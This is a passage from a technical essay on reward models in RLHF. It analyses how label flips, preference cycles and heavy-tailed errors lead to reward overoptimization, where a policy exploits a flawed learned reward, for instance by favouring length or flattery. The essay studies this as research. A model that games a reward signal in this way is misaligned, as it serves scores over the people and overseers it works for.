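| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
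| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

At a 10% flip rate, accuracy barely moves because the model gets about as many pairs newly right as newly wrong. Two clean models trained from different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not have caused all the reordering. But the test labels contain errors too, which makes the measured fall in accuracy smaller than the real one. If 10–15% of them are wrong, as Wu estimates, a measured fall of 4.5 points means a real fall of about 6.

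### Flipping close calls

Wu also flipped specific groups of pairs. Flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa reordered 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Which pairs are flipped matters because real errors are not uniform. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

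But this test is much harsher than ordinary rater error. Raters who find a pair difficult may be close to guessing, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. The theorem for uneven flip rates doesn't cover complete reversal.

The direction of the result is also hard to explain. At the start of training, when all rewards are about equal, every label has the same weight in the loss, and pairs whose responses differ more move the model further. If the true reward gaps follow a normal distribution and the clean labels are correct, the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps provide 58% of the initial push towards the true reward, and the 30% with the smallest gaps provide 7%. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps should then leave 86% of the push, while reversing those on the pairs with the largest gaps should move the model slightly away from the true reward.

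Wu suggests that close calls contribute disproportionately to what the model learns. This is plausible late in training, when clear pairs have little further effect because the model already predicts them well. But a clear pair with a reversed label would still have a large effect, because the model's prediction would be far from the label. The result needs replication before developers conclude that errors on close calls do the most damage.

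### Random labels without random scores

Wu then checked whether the rewards depended on response length. The Pearson correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at a 10% flip rate and 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Shrinking every reward by the same factor wouldn't change this correlation, so it can't explain the rise to 0.29.

At 50%, the rank correlation between reward and length, which uses only their order, peaked at 0.39. Wu compares this with the clean model's 0.16, but that figure is a Pearson correlation, so the comparison exaggerates the change. A rank correlation of 0.39 means roughly that the longer of two randomly chosen responses received the higher reward 63% of the time, so the model was not sorting responses purely by length.

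Labels flipped at 50% contain no information about quality or length. In a dataset this large, chance alone would shift the share of labels favouring the longer response by only about 0.1 percentage points. The preference for length must therefore have come from the model or the training process.

Afsharrad and colleagues' results with fully random labels fit this. Their model got 67% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right and only 40% of RM-Bench's safety pairs, whereas random rewards would have given accuracy near 50% in every category. RM-Bench also varies the style of its answers. The model was right 54% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 37% when the wrong answer did, so it tended to give elaborate answers higher rewards, which it could not have learned from its labels.

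### Selection and training with noisy preferences

Wu tested whether corrupted rewards lead to worse choices by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and running best-of-N with each reward model. Wu then used the clean reward model to judge the quality of the selected responses. Selecting with the clean model improved the score by 0.335, and the improvement shrank as the flip rate rose, to roughly zero at 50%.

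This test favours the clean model because it uses that model's own scores as the standard. A corrupted model loses points whenever it disagrees with the clean one, even if the clean one is wrong, and the test can't detect any bias they share. It therefore shows that label flips changed which responses won, but not how much worse those responses were.

Wu also found that every reward model's own scores kept rising with N, even at a 50% flip rate, and called this an illusion of optimization. But the same would happen with random scores, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of 8.

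Gao and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by using a separate standard, an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preferences. They used it to label new pairs, added errors to those labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

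Below a 30% error rate, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Each 10 points of flips reduces the majority's lead by the same amount, so the lead must have shrunk considerably before the policy's performance suffered badly. Training was still worthwhile at a 45% error rate, but with completely random labels the win rate fell below 50%, which means training was worse than leaving the model alone.

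If noise only removed information, training on random labels should have left the win rate at about 50%. Instead, it evidently changed the policy for the worse. But random changes to a trained model can make it worse without any consistent bias. DPO also has no separate reward model, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about fitted rewards.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found larger effects in simulated robot tasks. Their learned rewards often failed even with perfect labels. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it spun the arm and reached the target only 10% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward reached it 83% of the time. Spinning fast had been slightly correlated with success in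 the training data.

Noise made such failures worse while test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues tested two kinds of noise. In the first, they flipped 10% of labels. In the second, a simulated rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Policy performance dropped sharply in both cases. They also compared the rewards learned under the second kind of noise with the true reward in a task where a robot feeds a person, using a measure on which 0 means equivalent.

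| Where they compared the rewards | Distance, clean labels | Distance, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Situations reached by the trained policies | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The noisy reward was closer to the truth on the training data but further from it in the situations that mattered for the policy. A test on held-out pairs similar to the training data would therefore have scored the worse reward higher.

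Training on more of the noisy data also made performance worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. The largest dataset consisted of all 52,326 pairs that can be made from 324 recordings, so it had many more labels than the smaller ones without covering a correspondingly wider range of behaviour. That may be why the errors did not average out as expected. The reward networks were also tiny by the standards of language models.

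### How random error becomes systematic

Flips weaken what the labels teach a reward model, but they don't weaken the leanings that it already has. Suppose training moves each feature's weight only part of the way, a, from its starting value to the value that fits the labels. For small gaps,

learned weight ≈ a(1 − 2ε) × weight in clean labels + (1 − a) × starting weight

Random label flips shrink only the first term. Suppose a is 0.8, and raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. The model starts with a weight of 0 on accuracy and a small weight of 0.2 on length.

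| Flip rate | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Length relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 | Only length remains |

At a 40% flip rate, a developer could restore the effect of accuracy on the policy by cutting β to a fifth, but that would also make the effect of length five times as large. Best-of-N has the same problem. With more labels, a approaches 1 and the initial leaning disappears, so this example is consistent with the theorems for unlimited data.

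Real reward models do start with leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared rewards for one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even with identical preference data and training settings, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained language models.

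The gap between reward models built on the two model families was widest early in training. When they were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Christian and colleagues didn't flip any labels, but their result implies that flips would make these differences last longer, because a model would learn less from each label.

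A model can also acquire a new bias because some features are easier to learn than others. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed linear classifiers with enough parameters to memorize all their training labels. Such a classifier can learn a complicated rule that gets every clean label right, or a simple shortcut that gets only a share γ of them right. Either way, it must memorize every label its rule gets wrong.

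Among n labels, the correct rule must memorize the εn flipped ones. The shortcut already fails on a share 1 − γ of clean labels. Flips turn some of these failures into matches and many of its successes into failures, so the number it must memorize is

n[(1 − γ)(1 − ε) + γε]

Subtracting εn leaves the extra memorization that the shortcut requires:

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2ε)

Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 labels, and a shortcut predicts the correct label 90% of the time. Without flips, a model that learns the shortcut has to memorize 100 labels, while one that learns the correct rule has to memorize none. At a 40% flip rate, the numbers are 420 and 400. The difference has shrunk from 100 labels to 20, which may be too small to outweigh the shortcut's simplicity. With five times as many labels, the difference would be 100 again.

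*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters tended to prefer longer responses in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu used. A reward model might therefore learn length as a shortcut when the labels are too noisy for it to learn a more complicated notion of quality. That would explain why the correlation with length rose at flip rates of 10% and 30%, but not why a preference for length remained at 50%.

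Qiao and Low found that random label errors had large effects on image classifiers. In one test, the type of bird usually matched the background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Randomly changing 10% of the labels cut accuracy in the worst-performing group from 87% to 61%. But training methods designed to resist shortcuts such as relying on the background did no better overall on real images, and Qiao and Low suspect the problem may be milder in practice than in their theory. Their theorem also concerns linear classifiers that memorize all their training data, while Wu's reward models were trained on each pair only once.

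Random label errors can have a systematic effect on a policy even if they favor no feature on average. The errors are random in the sense that they would differ if someone drew the labels again, but a developer usually trains a policy on one fitted reward, whose mistakes stay the same throughout training. One reward model might overvalue long answers and another short ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that noisier comparisons increased the average regret of fitted rewards and made it vary more. An ensemble could average out the errors that differ between reward models.

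### An experiment to separate bias from lost signal

None of these experiments shows whether random flips create a consistent bias or only make each reward model less reliable. To find out, a researcher could train many reward models at each flip rate, each with a different random seed and a new selection of flipped labels, and test them on two sets of response pairs. In one set, the paired responses would differ only in accuracy, and in the other, only in length.

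If label flips only remove signal, the average reward gaps for accuracy and length should shrink together. At a 50% flip rate, both should average zero across models, even if individual models strongly favour long or short answers. If random error becomes a consistent bias, the gap for length should shrink less than the gap for accuracy and should not average zero at a 50% flip rate.

The researcher should also train models on about 57,900 clean labels, which by the earlier formula for close pairs contain about as much information as 160,800 labels with 20% flipped. If both sets produce the same preference for length, the cause is a shortage of information, and more labels should help. If the set with flips produces a stronger preference, the flips do further damage, perhaps because the model memorizes them. Repeating the test with different pretrained models, and with training labels that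 favour long and short responses equally often, would show where the preference comes from.

A first check could be whether Wu's five DeBERTa models trained at a 50% flip rate all favour longer responses. If they do, the preference probably comes from something they share, such as pretraining. If some favour shorter responses, it more likely comes from randomness in each training run.

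## What optimization selects from a flawed reward

Once a developer has fitted a reward model, its error, r̂(y) − r*(y), is a fixed function of the response, even if random label flips caused it. The errors may average zero over all the responses a policy could produce, but optimization favours responses with high learned reward. A response can score highly because it is good or because its error is positive, so selecting high scores also selects positive errors.

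### A normal model of selection

If the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 sampling with a perfect learned reward selects a response whose true reward is on average 1.77 above the mean.

If the reward model adds an independent normal error, also with a standard deviation of 1, the learned reward has a standard deviation of √2, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. The true reward and the error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this increase. The true reward rises by 1.25, and the reward model overrates the selected response by 1.25.

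For normal variables in general,

true gain = m_N × Cov₀(r*, r̂) / (standard deviation of r̂)

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This is the covariance rule for weak optimization pressure, except that here it holds at any N.

To add a systematic bias, let Q be quality and F a feature such as flattery. Q and F are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is Q − 0.5F, because flattery does some harm. The learned reward is Q + bF, where b is now the weight on flattery. The true gain is m_N × (1 − 0.5b)/√(1 + b²).

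| Weight on flattery, b | True gain, best-of-16 | True gain, best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (correct) | 1.97 | 3.16 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

At b = 1 the reward model gives flattery the wrong sign, but selection still improves the responses because it also selects for quality. At b = 3 selection makes them worse. Independent error can't make them worse, and best-of-16 still gains 0.56 even when the error's standard deviation is three times the signal's.

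In this model, more optimization pressure never changes a gain into a loss, so a developer who found that best-of-4 improved the responses could safely increase N. This isn't true of real reward models, where further optimization can reverse an earlier gain.

### Curves that rise and then fall

In the classic measurements, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label 100,000 comparisons without noise. The paper then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a language model against these models. As optimization pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

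Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the true reward:

best-of-N: d(a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − c · log d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2c). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels raised the true reward. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

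The labels in this experiment contained no flips, no cycles and no bias relative to the true reward, so overoptimization can result from a reward model that generalizes imperfectly, even without a flawed rater.

Gao and colleagues prove that independent normal error can't produce the fall. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, such as answers so long that extra length has stopped helping. We can illustrate this in the normal model by adding a curve to the true reward. Let F now be length, and let the true reward be Q + F − 0.8F², so that extra length helps up to a point and then hurts. The learned reward is Q + F, the best straight-line fit to the starting policy's responses.

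| N | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

This curve has nearly the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and m_N is about 1.3d over this range. The straight part of the true reward therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, and the curved part subtracts roughly a multiple of d². A check at N = 16 would have shown a clear gain and no sign of the later fall.

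More labels delay the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then no method that learns from M comparisons can gain more than

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further pressure can't raise this limit. The bound is the same for noiseless labels and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise.

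In the paper's main experiment, the highest true reward reached at any N was nearly linear in √(log M), where M is the number of labels (R² = 0.992). A linear fit in log M did almost as well (0.990), while one in √M did much worse (0.803). Under either of the better fits, returns to more labels diminish steeply. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

### Adding random flips

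*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models, both with and without flipping 25% of the labels. Overoptimization under best-of-N was hard to observe without the flips, even up to N = 12,500, but became visible when they were added.

In the normal model, flipping 25% of the labels roughly halves the signal but leaves the estimation error unchanged, so the error doubles relative to the signal. If the error was half the size of the signal before the flips, the best-of-16 gain falls from 1.58 to 1.25, and restoring it takes about four times as many labels. But this can only shrink the gain. The true reward can fall only if the errors also depend on the response in some way that independent normal error does not. One possible reason for such dependence is that flips weaken the labels' effect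 on the model without weakening its existing biases, such as the preference for length that Wu found under random labels.

To try to limit the damage, Coste and colleagues also trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With best-of-N, the ensembles improved final performance over a single reward model by about 30% without label flips and by up to about 75% with them. With flips, the true reward still fell when they selected by the mean score, but not when they used the lowest score or penalized disagreement.

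Averaging the five models' scores fails because one model's large overestimate can still give a response the highest mean. Flipped labels made the models disagree more from the start. During reinforcement learning on the mean score, the variance among the models then grew about 2.5 times, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some of them overrated. With the penalty, the variance grew by about 20%.

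Combining either cautious score with a KL weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization in reinforcement learning. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also reduced performance substantially. Ordinary validation did little to identify the vulnerable reward models. In one set of five, some models overoptimized despite having lower validation losses than one that didn't, which had the highest loss in the set.

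These methods, like Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble, can't remove errors that all five reward models share, including any learned from the same flipped labels. The experiment couldn't measure rater bias, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the true reward.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) compared human labels with two kinds of simulated labels. One came from a single GPT-4 prompt that gave consistent answers. The other came from 13 simulated raters, built from several language models and prompts, with 25% of the labels then flipped. As optimization continued, the policy's win rate rose and later fell with human labels and with the 13 raters, but it didn't fall with the single GPT-4 rater. This overoptimization was strongest when the simulated labels combined several raters with flips, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone.

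The same GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels and judged the results, which makes the smooth GPT-4 curve less reassuring. If the prompt favored some answers because of a bias, training on its labels would have taught the policy that bias, and the same prompt would then have scored the policy higher for it. A separate test avoids this problem by having people compare each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

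| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human labels | 55% |

Before any of their labels were flipped, the 13 raters agreed with human majorities about as often as the GPT-4 prompt did, at 65%. Training on the raters' labels after flipping nevertheless gave no improvement that people could see. The two sets of labels differed in more than the flips, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to random error. The result is still some evidence that random errors can do harm in practice when data are limited, as they were for Dubois and colleagues, who had 10,000 comparisons.

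### When a few errors are enormous

Two reward models with the same average error can behave very differently under selection if one makes rare, huge mistakes. For example, a reward model might score responses perfectly except for a glitch that adds 10 to one response in a thousand, regardless of its quality.

| N | True gain |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |

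At N = 16 the glitch hardly ever appears. At N = 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one response has it, and a response with the glitch is selected whether or not it is good. By N = 10,000 several responses usually have it, and the reward model can pick the best of them, so the true gain starts to recover. An error that is independent of quality can thus cause overoptimization if it isn't normally distributed.

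*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors in the reward can be arbitrarily large. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their central result is that a KL penalty can fail completely when the learned reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can raise its average learned reward by about 10 if its reward exceeds some huge value t with probability 10/t and it otherwise behaves as before. The table shows the KL divergence between the changed policy and the original for two distributions of learned reward.

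| Chance of exceeding t at the start | t | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. The policy can therefore gain an arbitrarily large amount of learned reward while almost all its responses stay the same. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to where it started, so nearly all of the apparent gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for selecting responses above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail,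 raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back towards its starting value.

Independent light-tailed error is far less dangerous. Let e be the error. Under the optimal KL-penalized policy, the average true reward is

E₀[r* · exp((r* + e)/β)] / E₀[exp((r* + e)/β)]

If e is independent of r*, the factor E₀[exp(e/β)] cancels from the numerator and denominator. The policy therefore has the same true reward as one trained at the same β on a perfect reward, although it moves further from its starting point. If r* has no upper limit, the true reward keeps rising as β falls, as Kwa and colleagues prove. If the error is heavy-tailed, the factor is infinite and does not cancel.

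Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the learned reward is exact, except that responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the average true reward is 0.87 among responses that score 2 and only 0.29 among those that score 4, because most of the very high scores belong to overrated mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, since even among the overrated responses, a better one needs a smaller error to reach the threshold. Either way, the average doesn't rise without limit, as it would with independent light-tailed error.

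They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave 30,000 sequences of random tokens scores that were roughly normally distributed. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were also roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

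Samples of this size can't reveal errors that occur once in a million responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that Starling overrated. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. This is good evidence against an easily exploited glitch in that reward model, though a stronger search might find one.

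Newer measurements don't settle whether the error in a learned reward is heavy-tailed. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tails of learned reward for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found everything from light to heavy. But they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Under Kwa and colleagues' definition, any reward with a maximum is light-tailed. Both teams also measured the learned reward itself, while the theory is about its error.

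Hsu and colleagues confirmed that optimizing a bounded reward can still reduce accuracy. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where they could check the answers, increasing N up to 1,024 typically raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors that depended on quality, rather than heavy tails, caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than public ones.

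If heavy tails turned out to be a problem, a different penalty would help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making rare responses much more common. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty rises further into the tail instead of falling. The paper proves that limiting this divergence keeps the learned reward bounded for a broad class of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones.

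### Errors that training never reaches

The results so far concern the responses a policy would favour if optimization ran to completion. Reinforcement learning approaches that point gradually, using responses that the current policy produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes which errors matter.

They analyse policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, without a KL penalty. In the simplest version, each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. During training, the logit changes at the rate

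π(y) × (r̂(y) − average r̂ under π)

A response therefore becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and this happens faster if it is already common. Two kinds of error are usually harmless. A bad response with the wrong score still loses probability if that score is below average. An error in the score of a very rare response has little effect on training.

An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit initially grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast as the best response's. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. Progress then nearly stops, because the best response is rare and its reward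 is only 0.2 above average. If the reward model mistakenly gave the mediocre response −1, training would move directly toward the best one.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough, but the proportional slowdown they can guarantee is more modest. If the best response starts with probability p, reaching it takes time of order at least p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most p^(−1) with the helpful error. Making the response a million times rarer multiplies the ratio of these bounds by less than three.

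The same mechanism makes some small errors harmful. If a flattering answer is common and receives a middling score, training can stall on it even though the reward model scores the honest answer highest.

Errors on rare responses can become harmful with enough optimization. Shang and colleagues' guarantee requires the starting probability of the misjudged responses to be exponentially small in the length of training. Best-of-N with a large N will select such responses, and so will a KL-penalized policy that reaches its optimum at a small β. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and its learned reward is 1 higher than every other response's, it makes up over 99% of the optimal policy at β = 0.05. Stopping early therefore gives some protection, at least against errors on responses that the starting policy seldom produces.

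Shang and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter in practice by training four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy on preference pairs with a version that ignores a misranking when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently improve the prediction, so errors on rare responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain so poorly.

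In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested the stalling effect directly by training a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so how often the model initially follows each instruction doesn't fully determine the outcome.

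### Collapse onto one member of a cycle

Optimization can amplify an error even when preferences cycle and no true reward exists. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With unlimited labels spread evenly across the three pairs, the learned rewards are equal and optimization leaves the policy unchanged.

Any imbalance in the data breaks this tie. With about 220 labels per pair, sampling error alone typically separates two of the scores by 0.1. Comparing A with B 50% more often than the other pairs gives A a lead of 0.1 over C and 0.2 over B. Dubois and colleagues used a KL weight of β = 0.02 when they trained on human labels. At that weight, a lead of 0.1 over both B and C multiplies A's odds against each by e⁵, or 148. At the optimum, a policy that initially produced the three responses equally often would produce A about 99% of the time. Training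 that stops early would move the policy less far.

A's average win rate against its two rivals is still one half. Raters comparing the new policy with the old one would prefer each about equally often, so the usual test would show neither harm nor benefit. But the policy has lost nearly all its variety, and who benefits depends on the accident. When the cycle comes from three equal groups of raters, one group now almost always gets its favourite response and another almost always gets the one it likes least.

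Over repeated rounds of training, a preference cycle can look like progress. Suppose the developer collects new labels by comparing the current favourite, A, with each of the alternatives. C beats A and A beats B, so the next reward model ranks C first and the policy moves to C. Each new policy wins about 70% of comparisons with the one before it, but in the second round B beats C, and in the third A beats B, which returns the policy to A.

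## Whether observed cycles are real preferences or noise

Retraining can keep moving a policy around a cycle only if the cycle is in the raters' preferences, not just in one batch of labels. A cycle in the labels is weak evidence of a cycle in the preferences, because chance produces cycles in labels even when a single reward fits everyone's preferences perfectly.

### How many cycles chance produces

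Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%. Those are odds of 3 to 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A beats C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If raters label each pair once, a cycle can arise in two ways:

A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 5.6%

B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 5.6%

About 11% of such triples therefore contain a cycle, although nobody has cyclic preferences. Flipping 20% of the labels raises the figure to 20%.

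The table compares single labels with the majority of 11 labels per pair. The last row is the earlier example of a real cycle.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Cycles, one label per pair | Cycles, majority of 11 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 60%, 60%, 69% | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| 75%, 75%, 90% | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| 70%, 70%, 30% (real cycle) | 37.0% | 78.4% |

Collecting more labels per pair removes chance cycles, unless the responses are exactly tied, and makes real cycles easier to detect. Under Bradley–Terry, three responses with one label per pair form a cycle with probability at most 25%.

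Whether labels form a cycle also depends on who labels which pair. Suppose the raters come from the three equal groups who rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Error-free labels then form a cycle 33% of the time if a different rater labels each pair, but never if one rater labels all three.

### Gambles designed to produce a cycle

The classic evidence for cycles within one person comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The main experiment used five gambles.

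| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a sector of a wheel, on which a difference of 1/24 is easy to overlook. Someone who ignores differences that small will compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances of winning in a and e differ by 4/24, which is easy to see, so the same person may choose e over a. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

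A rater could judge responses in the same way. Suppose each answer in a series is slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the one before. A rater who overlooks small inaccuracies prefers each answer to the previous one, yet may prefer the first answer to the last. Collecting more labels would not remove this cycle.

Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to cycles, then had each of them choose between each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people can have consistent and predictable cycles.

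### Changing one's mind without contradicting oneself

Under Tversky's criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time should also choose A over C at least half the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that a person can violate this criterion without ever having a cyclic preference.

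Their example is an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two suggested places is closer to that day's classroom. Ranking the places by distance from each of the three classrooms gives the same rankings as those of the three groups. The academic therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, but has a consistent ranking every day.

Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested whether any mix of consistent rankings could explain the choices. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for any three options

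P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

With up to five options, choices always fit some mix of rankings if every three options satisfy this limit. The academic's choices add up to exactly 2. The 70% cycle adds up to 2.1, so raters who merely disagree with one another couldn't produce it. Random flips couldn't push a mix of rankings over the limit either, because they pull all three rates towards one half.

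Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded a limit, but only one violation was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Eight tests would produce a p-value that low by chance about 8% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 data sets from other studies, each pooling many people's choices. Twelve exceeded a limit. Four of those violations were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

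They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Besides Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, they used a set with equal average winnings and a set that paid in gift certificates. Only two of the 54 sets of choices failed the test, again no more than chance would produce. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01. By chance alone, the probability that any of the 18 students would fail two of the three tests at that level is about 0.5%. That student may well have had real cycles, although people can also fail the test when they have to choose between options they like equally.

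Counting cycles would not have singled out the student who failed the test. Twenty rounds of choices among five gambles contain 200 triples, and choosing by coin toss would make 50 of them cyclic on average. That student had 29 and 46 cyclic triples in the two sets, while another student had 55 and passed.

Passing doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person with a stable cyclic preference who chooses against it a third of the time would also pass. A group split evenly between two opposite cycles would pass too, because the pooled rates would all be 50%.

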